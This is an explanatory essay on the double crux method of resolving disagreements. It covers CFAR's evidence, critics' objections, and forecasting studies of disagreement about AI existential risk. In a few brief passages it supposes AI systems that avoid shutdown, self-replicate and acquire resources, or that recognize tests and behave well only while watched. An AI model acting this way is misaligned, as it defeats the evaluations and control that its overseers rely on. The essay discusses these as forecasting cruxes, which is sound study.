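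In the strong version of double crux, both people know the method and have agreed to use it. In the weak version, only one person knows it and tries to improve the conversation alone. For the weak version, Sabien advises approaching the other person with the question "What do you see that I don't?" and being the first to expose one's own reasons. If Luis had never heard of double crux, Hanna could ask what he had seen go wrong with probes and tell him which result would make her give up on them. He might not share his own reasons in return, and Sabien warns that people can tell when someone is only feigning openness to draw them out. Tyre said in 2017 that he used such one-sided methods much more often than the symmetrical one, partly because the other person doesn't need any training.

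### How it fails

Some conversations move from a practical question to philosophy. One reader of Arnold's *Musings* had twice tried double crux on a concrete problem and ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare, although both people were utilitarians. Other readers thought this should count as a success because the pair had found their underlying disagreement. That may be true of a debate about abortion, but Hanna and Luis would still have to advertise a job in March, even if all they had found by then was a philosophical disagreement.

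The method can also keep people talking when they should be reading about the subject. A reader of the handbook chapter described several users arguing much as people who knew no medicine might argue over whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched their own beliefs for a crux and never opened a textbook. Sabien mentions research and experiments, but most of his instructions are about what the two people already believe.

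Other people refuse to imagine that they are wrong. A commenter on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* gave the example of asking someone what they would think if vaccines did cause autism, and being told only that vaccines don't. Tyre agreed that this happens and added that an audience makes it worse, because a casual listener can mistake "that would change my mind" for an endorsement of the claim. When he facilitates serious conversations, he prefers to set aside at least four hours. Most of that time goes to dealing with defensiveness and translating what one person means into terms the other can use, and comparatively little to finding cruxes.

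A skeptic on LessWrong thought the technique had almost no use, because disagreements between reasonable people are nearly always too easy for it or too hard. People can look up the longitude of Tokyo, and no conversation will settle a difference in basic values. Keys had given examples in between. Two founders disagree about whether their start-up should spend most of its effort improving the product, or two housemates disagree about whether a dinner party should have music. In both cases, as in Hanna and Luis's decision, the people want roughly the same thing, have to act together, and can't look up the answer.

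### How the teaching changed

Tyre taught double crux more than anyone else connected with CFAR, and he came to reject the five-step list as a guide to running a conversation. He sees it as an early attempt to name some useful moves. In his experience, people rarely find a double crux by writing separate lists and comparing them. More often, one person makes a point and the other checks whether it would change their own mind.

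Tyre's replacement has four moves, which he teaches with a third person as facilitator. The facilitator restates the first person's point to check their understanding, and asks whether that person would change their mind if it were false. The facilitator then asks whether the second person believes the point, and whether they would change their mind if it were true. In Tyre's deliberately silly example, Barbra opposes tea because she thinks it causes cancer, and would accept it if it didn't. Alex thinks the cancer claim is crazy but would give up tea if it were true, so the claim is their double crux. In a real conversation, any of the four moves may take fifteen minutes. With a facilitator, Hanna and Luis could have skipped the lists and started from Luis's remark that probes fail on new models.

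Beginners practice as facilitators because it is hard to steer a conversation and examine their own beliefs at the same time. Tyre doubted that most participants learned to identify double cruxes from CFAR's class, which lasted 55 to 70 minutes. He thought he could teach the basic skill in about three hours. In his view, the class's most important effect was to spread the word "crux", which people could then use in ordinary conversation.

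Arnold asked why the technique had hardly spread beyond CFAR's circle. He answered that both people need dozens of skills, from noticing their own anger to letting the other person back down without embarrassment, and that each must also trust that the other has them. He proposed a norm for heated public arguments. The two people would stop, decide whether the matter was worth pursuing, and continue in private until they at least agreed on where they disagreed. They would then publish a short note that both had approved. In a later series of posts, *Keep your beliefs cruxy and your frames explicit*, he warned that some disagreements take hours to resolve and others take years. He put more weight on noticing what would change one's own mind, which a person can practice alone.

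### What CFAR measured

CFAR collected data on double crux at its workshops. Participants paired off, found something to disagree about and had about 20 minutes to try the technique, with a few staff members available to help. Afterwards they rated from 0 to 10 how easily they had found an interesting disagreement and how valuable the conversation had been. They also said whether they had found a double crux, choosing from "no", "sort of", "almost" and "yes".

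In the 2017 discussion of Lewis's critique, Keys reported the results for 124 people, 49% of whom answered "yes". The average rating was 6.96 for ease and 7.82 for value. People who had found a double crux rated the value of their conversation 8.08 on average, and the rest rated it 7.56.

Keys also gave averages for people who found a disagreement easily (rated the ease at 7 or more). Subtraction then gives the average value for every combination.

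| | Found a double crux | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Found a disagreement easily | 8.35 (43 people) | 7.9 (43 people) |
| Had more difficulty | 7.4 (18 people) | 6.8 (20 people) |

Participants who found a double crux rated the conversation 0.4 to 0.7 points higher, and those who easily found a disagreement rated it 0.9 to 1.2 points higher. The choice of topic therefore seems to have mattered more to participants than whether they reached the goal of the exercise. Even people who had trouble finding a disagreement and didn't find a double crux rated the conversation at nearly 7, which suggests that much of the score reflects the pleasure of talking to an interesting person for 20 minutes. The 124 participants talked in pairs, so the ratings cover only about 62 conversations. The form had no question about whether participants had changed their minds.

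The 49% is hard to reconcile with Tyre's view that most participants didn't learn to identify double cruxes in the class. The staff may have found the cruxes for them, or some may have said "yes" to claims that wouldn't have changed both their minds.

Sabien had said he would value the technique highly if people could find double cruxes in 40 to 70% of disagreements, and somewhat less at 25 to 40%. At 10 to 25% he would lean toward dropping it, and a figure below 10% would confuse him. The survey result is in the top range if every "yes" was correct. If only half were, the true figure is just under 25%, in the range where he would lean toward dropping the technique. The participants had also chosen their topics for the exercise, so their success rate may not apply to disagreements that arise naturally.

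Sabien named other results that would sharply reduce his support. One was finding that, for more than half of the people who reported valuable experiences, the lesson hadn't stuck or the feeling had been temporary. Another was finding a rival technique that was equally easy to teach and looked promising after trials with 30 or more people. Neither result concerns whether people who use double crux end up with more accurate beliefs.

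CFAR also compared two groups at one workshop. Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the participants in the usual way, while Sabien talked with the other half about how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what a good one is like. Sabien reported that the double crux half did noticeably better when the participants later tried to resolve intellectual disagreements. He gave no figures and did not say who had judged the conversations.

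As Sabien pointed out, the main problem with this comparison is that nobody had told his half to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions. Tyre attributes about 60% of the power of double crux to being specific. If he is right, a class on being specific that never mentioned cruxes might have done nearly as well. A better test would tell both halves to make their disagreements concrete, and have the conversations scored by people who didn't know which class the speakers had taken. The split workshop was the only such comparison that anyone from CFAR described in the 2017 discussion, and the later handbook chapter still lists the technique as awaiting formal study. Long discussions between forecasters have since produced better measurements of cruxes, but they did not test CFAR's class.

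### Lewis's objections to the evidence

Lewis thought this evidence should persuade nobody, including CFAR. The people who judged the technique had developed it, and CFAR's income and reputation depended on good results. Many participants had spent thousands of dollars on fees and travel and would feel foolish if they had learned nothing. They had also spent several days with friendly instructors and like-minded people, which could improve their opinion of everything they were taught. He compared CFAR's instructors to a chiropractor who sees patients get better every day. Rationalists would tell the chiropractor to discount that experience almost entirely, so he thought the instructors should do the same with theirs.

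Sabien had complained that critics ignored CFAR's experience with several hundred workshop participants, or well over a thousand people if one included short classes at conferences. He wanted critics who thought the reports were false to say that CFAR was lying or that participants felt pressured to give a good report. Lewis replied that sincere people fall for biases all the time, and that CFAR existed because of this. He argued that more reports of the same kind wouldn't help because they would share the same faults, and he declined an offer to try double crux with an instructor for the same reason.

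Lewis offered to bet at three to one that CFAR would publish no peer-reviewed work in psychology or a related field within 24 months, and at four to one that if a CFAR study did pass peer review, it would show no significant benefit on an objective measure chosen in advance. Another participant objected that publishing in a good psychology journal involves about 300 hours of useless bureaucracy, and suggested that a trusted outsider judge the quality of the data instead. Lewis accepted the change. The objection explains why CFAR had no journal article, but not why its best comparison first appeared deep in a comment thread, without numbers.

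People who evaluate complicated programs in public health, Lewis's former field, want to know how a program works as well as whether it works. CFAR's staff and supporters gave him several explanations of how double crux works. It might stop people from arguing like lawyers, expose reasons that were only rationalizations, or reveal that two people were looking at a problem in different ways. All of these could be true, but each would call for a different class on double crux.

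Sabien's best reply was that looking for cruxes is partly a way to make people more curious and open-minded. In his experience, telling people to be that way had little effect, but telling them to look for cruxes helped. Similarly, it is better to tell people that an experiment on breathing is about arithmetic, because they start to breathe strangely if they know its real subject. This is plausible, and it would explain why many people like the method without often finding a true double crux. Outsiders could check the claim by counting how often people ask questions or concede a point before and after the class.

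### What good philosophers do instead

Lewis's alternative was the approach he had seen able philosophers take. Two people work through the considerations most likely to shift someone's credence, choosing the order by how far they disagree about each one and how resilient their views on it are.

The two people don't need to share a crux, and they can discuss different things in turn. An atheist might attack the argument that God allows evil for the sake of free will, while the theist attacks the atheist's view of morality. The atheist may have little at stake in the argument about free will, and may grant the theist's account of free will to see whether the rest of the argument holds up. Lewis also thought that philosophers were better at knowing when to stop. If an important consideration was new to him, he often thought he should go and read about it to save everyone time.

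Sabien thought that this procedure and double crux were about 85% the same, and Lewis put the overlap at 25%. The difference depends on whether "double crux" means only the search for a shared crux or also everything CFAR teaches along with it. Sabien also thought it unfair to compare an afternoon's class with the habits of people who had practiced argument for thousands of hours. He believed that one to four hours of double crux could make someone about a quarter as good as those people, though he had no measurements to support this.

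Lewis's evidence for his alternative was no better than CFAR's. It consisted of his impressions of people he admired, and he expected readers to be wary of it. When someone asked for a case in which a philosopher had switched sides because of discussion, he said he wasn't sure he could give one. The closest he could think of was Ludwig Wittgenstein, who rejected much of his first book in his second and credited the economist Piero Sraffa with most of its important ideas.

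Still, Lewis's procedure is the safer one to start with. If Hanna and Luis rank their considerations by how much each would shift their views, the claim about probes will be near the top of both lists and they will find their double crux anyway. If they have no double crux, they can still have the most useful discussion available without feeling that they have failed.

### Attempts in public

Critics kept asking for a real example they could read. In October 2017 a LessWrong user opened the *Productive Disagreement Practice Thread*, where people could post controversial opinions and try to resolve the resulting disagreements. In one exchange, about whether discussion threads belonged on the site's front page, one person proposed two possible double cruxes and the other replied that the two of them probably just agreed.

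The longest exchange was between Arnold and a user called gjm, and Arnold republished it as *Double Crux Example*. Arnold had proposed that LessWrong should display *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Yudkowsky, prominently on its front page. He thought the novel inspired some readers to become more ambitious, as it had him. He would change his mind if it drove away too many people who would have contributed a lot. gjm thought the novel would put off more useful newcomers than it attracted, and listed several findings that would change that view.

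They soon agreed that established users didn't need to see the novel, which left only newcomers. gjm divided newcomers into five groups, including people the book would inspire, people who dislike fan fiction, and people who would mock the site to others. The question was whether the benefits across all five groups outweighed the harms. gjm called this "probably a double-crux" but doubted it was useful, because anyone can say that a decision depends on whether its good effects outweigh its bad ones.

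That doubt was justified. The claim meets the definition, but it restates the original question without identifying anything to look up. Arnold did propose something observable, a survey of how much the novel and other writings had affected readers' ambitions and goals. Both would have counted the result as evidence but not as decisive, so it was a consideration and not a crux. gjm moved slightly toward Arnold's view without changing sides. Arnold was by then willing to replace the novel with a less conspicuous link to "rationality fiction", but he said gjm had persuaded him of the problem in a different thread. The exchange was polite and made both positions much clearer, as a good ordinary discussion might have.

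Sarah Constantin and John Salvatier made an earlier attempt in front of an audience at a CFAR alumni reunion, which Constantin (2017) describes in *Gleanings from Double Crux on “The Craft is Not The Community”*. Salvatier thought a post of hers undervalued the intellectual side of the rationality community. She replied that she doubted there was an intellectual community worth preserving. Salvatier was working on how people think creatively but had published nothing about it, and she asked how an outsider could tell that he was making progress. He argued that the informal stage of a project, before anyone tries to produce results, matters most. After some discussion, she agreed.

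Constantin and Salvatier disagreed about whether projects like his were making progress, and Constantin called this their double crux. Lewis doubted that one successful project would change her mind about the whole community, or that Salvatier would give up on the community if his own project failed. The first doubt is a little unfair, because she was writing about such projects in general and said the community should support them if they were producing promising methods, which is close to a crux for her. The second doubt seems right, since she doesn't report what Salvatier would conclude if the projects were going nowhere. The conversation produced a fairly clear crux for Constantin and a real change of mind on a different point.

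Two audience members later described it in the comments on Arnold's *Musings*. One said they learned more about double crux from watching than from anything written about it. The other noticed that neither speaker represented the audience's views, and thought the two could have changed each other's minds "without ever coming near points I considered relevant".

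## How much a crux is worth: measurements from a dispute about AI risk

We can use the three numbers that Hanna and Luis each wrote down before their experiment to calculate how much the result matters to each of them and how far it should narrow their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute has made similar calculations for a much bigger dispute, about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

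### Turning a crux into a number

In one of the institute's examples, a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and names a crux that has a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, their credence will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their credence will rise to 29.7%. They have a 20% chance of moving by 18.8 percentage points and an 80% chance of moving by 4.7, so on average they expect to move by

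0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 points.

As in the test of Lewis's crux rule, the average of the possible later credences, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the present credence. People who are sure that next year's evidence will make them more worried should therefore be more worried already. In 10,000 possible futures, the crux comes true in 2,000, and 6.2% of those, or 124, end in catastrophe. Of the other 8,000, 29.7%, or 2,376, end in catastrophe. The total is 2,500 catastrophes, which matches the 25% that the person started with. The expected fall and the expected rise are both 3.76 points, so they cancel out.

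The same rule limits how much people with very low credences can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to later reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

Counting in points has a drawback. It treats a change from 50% to 51% like a change from 0.1% to 1.1%, although the second makes the catastrophe eleven times as likely. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's full report, therefore used a logarithmic scale. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The value of information of a question, as a measure of changed forecasts, is the improvement they expect in their log score on the ultimate question, U, from learning whether the crux, C, comes true:

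VOI = P(C) × K(P(U given C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × K(P(U given not C), P(U))

Here K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new credence p is from an old credence r:

K(p, r) = p × log(p/r) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

With logarithms to base 10, the worried person's crux is worth about 0.0127. That figure is hard to interpret alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the most any question could be worth to the same person, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% probability, the maximum is 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% of it.

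The percentage depends heavily on the scale. Learning the truth about U would move this person by 37.5 points on average, so the crux's 7.5 points are worth 20% of certainty. On the logarithmic scale, the same crux is worth 5%.

The value of discrimination measures how much the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues define the gap, G, as the log score that each person would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other were right, added together. Then

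VOD = G now − [m × G if C + (1 − m) × G if not C]

where m is a compromise between the two people's credences in C, calculated as the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means that the two people should disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative result means that they should disagree more.

Hanna's odds on the probe are 7 to 3 and Luis's are 1 to 4, which gives an m of about 43%. They are now 44 percentage points apart. After the experiment they would be 10 or 15 points apart, depending on the result, or about 13 on average, so they have an excellent crux.

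### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The institute's researchers had already tried to get people to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, discussed threats to humanity for four months in 2022. The organizers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

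Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't talked enough or hadn't heard the best arguments. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all had given AI extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists familiar with AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in December 2025.

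The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. On each call, they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with outside experts on AI risk.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. Nearly all concerned events before 2030. For each question, participants gave their credence that the event would happen and their credence in catastrophe if it did. The researchers then used the averaging rule to calculate each participant's credence in catastrophe if the event didn't happen. They dropped 13 answers, 2% of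 the total, because the numbers were inconsistent.

"Catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but many changes had little to do with the discussions. Three of the six attributed their change to how governments and the public reacted to AI after the release of GPT-4, shortly before the project began. One of those three lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%.

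Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. When the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the lists people wrote for their opponents closely matched the opponents' own. People can list an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Still, 80 hours is far more than most people spend on a disagreement.

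### What would move each side

The best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar group that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, would find by the end of 2030 that AI could plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting the ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

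The table gives the median answers for some of the questions. Each row lists the credence in an event, then the credence in catastrophe if the event happens, then the credence in catastrophe if it doesn't. Each figure is a separate median, so the averaging rule doesn't have to hold within a row.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities | 25%; then 25% or 22.8% | 1%; then 1% or 0.1% |
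| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%; then 6% or 32.4% | 3%; then 0.1% either way |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%; then 28% or 16.7% | 5%; then 1% or 0.02% |
| Superforecasters are at least 90% sure that some technology will be able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40%; then 25% either way | 20%; then 0.75% or 0.19% |
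| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5%; then 40% or 18.9% | 2%; then 0.2% or 0.12% |
| The US requires testing of AI before release | 80%; then 21% either way | 10%; then 0.1% either way |

A finding of dangerous capabilities would make the median skeptic ten times as worried, but that skeptic gives such a finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence would come from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried after years of progress without one.

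Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants called Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, puts the risk at 0.2% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The gap would grow to about 30.3 points if evaluators find the capabilities and shrink to 19.2 if they don't. The compromise probability that evaluators find them is 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the crux should narrow the gap by 5.35%, to 21.48 points, but weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives about 21.7. The 5.35% is the reduction on the logarithmic scale, and they seem to have applied it to the gap in points.

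The expected narrowing also depends on whose credence in the finding we use. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance, so the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because by the averaging rule she expects no net change in her own view, and Blake would hardly move. Blake gives the finding only 15%, and so expects Yael to become less worried and the gap to shrink to about 20.9 points. Each person expects the gap to narrow only to the extent that they expect the result to surprise the other.

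The two groups' strongest cruxes were mostly different. Those of the concerned participants were about alignment research, war between major powers and dangerous capabilities. Those of the skeptics were about lethal technologies and about AI that sought power or swung an election by itself. An investigation that resolved one group's crux would often leave the other group's views unchanged.

For both groups, the strongest crux before 2030 was whether people who thought like them would change their minds. Superforecasters changing their view was worth 1.15% of the maximum to the median skeptic. Alignment researchers changing theirs was worth 2.43% to the median concerned participant but nothing to the median skeptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That inference is sensible, but this kind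 of crux doesn't tell anyone what evidence to look for. It could also widen the disagreement, because if alignment researchers don't change their minds, the concerned participants become more worried and the skeptics stay where they are.

These rankings come from small groups, and many questions changed rank when the researchers repeatedly redrew groups of 11 from their data. Some answers were also unstable. One question was about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise their credence in catastrophe to 37%, but after an hour the median answer was 17%.

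No single question was worth much to a whole group, but individuals' own best questions were worth more, at 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. The researchers didn't ask how people would react if several events happened together, so the combined value of the cruxes could be much larger than that of any one of them, or hardly larger if the events tend to occur together.

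### Whether a decisive question could exist

The institute argues that these numbers are small because, when two people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement. "If such a question existed," it writes, "they would already disagree less."

Hanna and Luis are a counterexample, and Rosenberg and colleagues give a starker one in a footnote. One person puts extinction from AI at 1% and another at 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. The first person gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Knowing whether the growth happens would therefore remove nearly all of their 39-point disagreement.

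We can see what such a question requires by supposing that two people would agree completely once they knew the answer. Their present gap is then

(difference in their credences in C) × (difference that C makes to U).

With the footnote's numbers, that is 43% × about 90%, or roughly 39 points. So a decisive question can exist alongside a large disagreement, provided the two people also disagree strongly about C and C matters a lot to both.

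The institute's argument is stronger if it means that people rarely keep such a strong disagreement about something they could soon observe. Where the answer is already available, they would probably look it up. But the study's own participants disagreed strongly about the near future. The median concerned participant gave mandatory testing in the US an 80% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 10%. In the ten-minute version of the METR question, the medians were 40% and 1%. The study lacked a question whose answer would greatly change both sides' credence in catastrophe.

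Rosenberg and colleagues suggest two explanations that fit this better. Events before 2030 may be weak evidence about the seventy years that follow, or the participants may have missed the best questions. The groups' longer-term forecasts support the first explanation. Both groups were close to 90% sure that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. However, the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The median probability given to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the skeptics.

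Part of the 20-point gap therefore concerns timing and what counts as a catastrophe. One reader of the institute's summary shared most of the concerned group's views but found the focus on extinction confusing, and thought extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. A gap remains under a milder definition, though. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the median skeptic gave 1%.

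Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. The skeptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. People who differ in this way may interpret the same event differently, and a better-worded question would only partly help.

### The questions in late 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030, but the outlook for at least one has already changed. It asked whether AI would be more accurate than a team of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave this a 33% chance and the median skeptic 19%. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. A yes in 2030 therefore looks much more likely than either group expected.

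The participants' own figures imply that a yes should change their views little. At least half of the skeptics who answered gave numbers that made the question worth nothing to them, and for the median concerned participant it was worth 0.2% of the maximum. Even a very surprising event can be a weak crux. Many participants expected very capable AI eventually, so a sign that it was coming sooner did not settle whether it would be dangerous.

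The superforecasters' record on AI progress has been poor. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at forecasts for the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less.

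This gives the skeptics a reason to reconsider any argument that depends on slow progress, such as the view that 2100 is too early for a dangerous AI. It is less relevant to whether such an AI would want to kill people or be able to. Rosenberg and colleagues had left open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecast for 2100.

The 22 participants would have to be asked again to learn whether they have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts see a 0.3% risk that AI will be involved in a catastrophe by 2030, and a 2% risk by 2050. Comparing these forecasts with the 20% and 0.12% from 2023 wouldn't show whether anyone changed their mind, because the newer figures come from a different panel and have earlier deadlines and different wording.

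### Scientists who tested their theories together

The 2023 project was a form of adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views agree on tests that could distinguish between them. Its participants would not get most of their results until 2030. In the social sciences, opponents can often run the experiment within months, which should make it easier for them to change their minds.

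In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 87 scholars how their adversarial collaborations had gone, and 29 of them, from 13 projects, replied. Of those who replied, about 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory held, and one objected that scientists' prior beliefs were irrelevant to science.

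None of the respondents said that the results had favored their opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. The results can't usually have favored both sides, so either the losers didn't reply or some respondents misjudged the outcome. Isch and colleagues consider both explanations and a third, that these projects seldom produce a clear winner. Three arbiters, neutral people who help opponents agree on methods, also replied. One had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but added that the results hadn't justified doing so.

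All the respondents came from projects that were published or close to publication. Isch and colleagues had identified one failed project, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The 34% therefore applies to people who got on well enough to finish. It also relies on respondents' memories and their judgments of someone else's beliefs, so it is much weaker evidence than the before-and-after forecasts from 2023.

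The scholars were more positive about the research itself. None thought it was worse than their other work, most thought it was better, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances. Because they had to justify each choice to an opponent, they examined decisions that would otherwise have passed without comment. This can reveal errors, which is valuable even if everyone keeps their theory. One respondent discovered that a choice in their own team's analysis had caused part of a dramatic conflict with an existing model.

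Looking for a shared test can also lead researchers to test something unimportant. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, describes this problem. The organizers want experiments on which every theory makes a prediction, but theories that try to explain different things may overlap only on side issues, and their supporters may need extra assumptions to make any prediction. If the prediction then fails, supporters can keep their theory because they never had much confidence in the prediction. Two researchers who insist on a double crux may likewise agree to test something that is convenient but matters little to either agenda.

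In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a joint project between scientists who disagreed. AI could reduce the labor of the long negotiations over methods that Isch and colleagues' respondents described, but that alone would not make people more willing to accept the result.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his work on superforecasters, is an author of the tournament paper, the 2023 study, the survey and the AI-assisted project, so much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers who favor the approach. But they also published results unfavorable to it, including that there was almost no persuasion in 2022 and 2023.

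### A talk that did move people

A much shorter event had a larger effect on its audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why superhuman AI threatens human survival. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

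Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine chose a higher range and the rest didn't change their answer. Two of the ten self-described experts chose a lower range, and the other eight didn't change theirs.

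An hour thus moved this audience's average estimate by about six points, while 80 hours of work barely moved the median skeptic's. One reason is that most of the argument was probably new to the Harvard audience, whereas the 2023 skeptics had already been through a four-month tournament. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its average estimate was about 50% before the talk. There was no comparison group. People answered the second survey right after hearing from a persuasive author, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

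The averaging rule gives another reason for caution. A whole audience can reasonably move in one direction after hearing the same surprising evidence. But if organizers could reliably predict that talks like this one would make people more worried, the audience should have allowed for that beforehand. A rise in worry or confidence shows that the event was persuasive, not that it made anyone's forecast more accurate.

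Evidence that addresses a person's own reasons can also change beliefs that seem fixed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a conversation with an AI durably reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory. The AI responded to the evidence each person found convincing, as a good partner in double crux would. But conspiracy theories concern past events, about which there is a great deal of evidence. Skeptics who want to see a real AI escape human control have no comparable evidence to look up, and neither do concerned participants, who hope never to see it happen.

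### From forecasts to research agendas

The 2023 study suggests that debating the overall chance of catastrophe would do little to help alignment researchers agree on what to work on. Ruth and Daniel could spend 80 hours each on that question and still disagree almost as much as when they began. They would probably understand each other better, and they might find out they were waiting for different evidence.

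Cruxes for a project can be worth more than those in the debate about 2100. Hanna and Luis are invented, but their decision has three features that debate lacked: the result arrives in two weeks, they disagree strongly about what it will be, and it bears directly on what they will do. On the institute's scale, the probe experiment is worth about 31% of the maximum to Hanna and 26% to Luis, compared with 5% for the worried person's crux.

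A crux can also change a person's forecast without changing their plan. Suppose the person at 25% would, like Daniel, stop paying for safeguards if their credence fell below 10%. They then have a one-in-five chance of changing course, because the crux could take them to 6.2%. If they would stop only below 5%, the crux could never change what they do, although its value measured by changes in forecast would be the same.

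The questions closest to research results mattered a good deal to the concerned group. If most careful experts accepted a solution to alignment in principle, the median concerned participant's credence in catastrophe would fall to 2%. If researchers built a capable language model that would never describe violence, and could explain in theory why it never would, the figure would be 8%. Several participants valued the second result mainly as a sign that people understood such models.

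Most participants seem to have read all the questions this way, forecasting what an event would reveal about the world in 2030 rather than how much the event itself would raise or lower the risk. New regulation, for example, might make AI safer but still be bad news if governments passed it because something alarming had happened. A funder choosing between Ruth and Daniel needs to know what difference another year of either project would make, which none of the study's questions covered.

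## Whether people know what would change their minds

Participants in the 2023 study predicted how each event would change their minds, but nobody knows yet whether they were right. The same doubt applies to any stated crux, because "If I learned that C was false, I would drop B" is also a prediction about oneself, and even honest people can get it wrong.

### Stated and operative cruxes

Suppose Daniel says he would give up control research if a year of thorough testing caught no model trying to subvert its safeguards. The tests catch nothing, but he carries on because he thinks a capable model would recognize a test and behave well until it was over. His stated crux was that testing would catch something, but his operative crux, the belief his plan depends on, was that models can hide their intentions from testers.

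The clearest sign of a mistaken crux is that someone gives up C and keeps B. If they drop B while still believing C, then C may well have been a crux, but they had overlooked another one. Keeping B can also have innocent explanations, which have to be ruled out. If Daniel doubts that the tests were thorough, he hasn't given up C, and we have learned nothing about his crux from the year. He may also have found a new reason to continue in the meantime. Both are easy to claim afterwards, so it helps to have a record from before the result.

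Psychologists have mostly studied whether people can explain choices they have already made, which is a different skill from predicting what would change their minds. But people who don't know why they made a decision are in a poor position to say what would reverse it.

### Explaining a choice already made

The best-known case for doubting such explanations is a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They argued that people are largely unaware of the processes behind their choices and work out an explanation afterwards, much as an onlooker would. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. However, because the pairs were identical, even a slight effect of position could decide the choice. Ruth and Daniel's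 projects, by contrast, differ in many ways that they have thought about for years.

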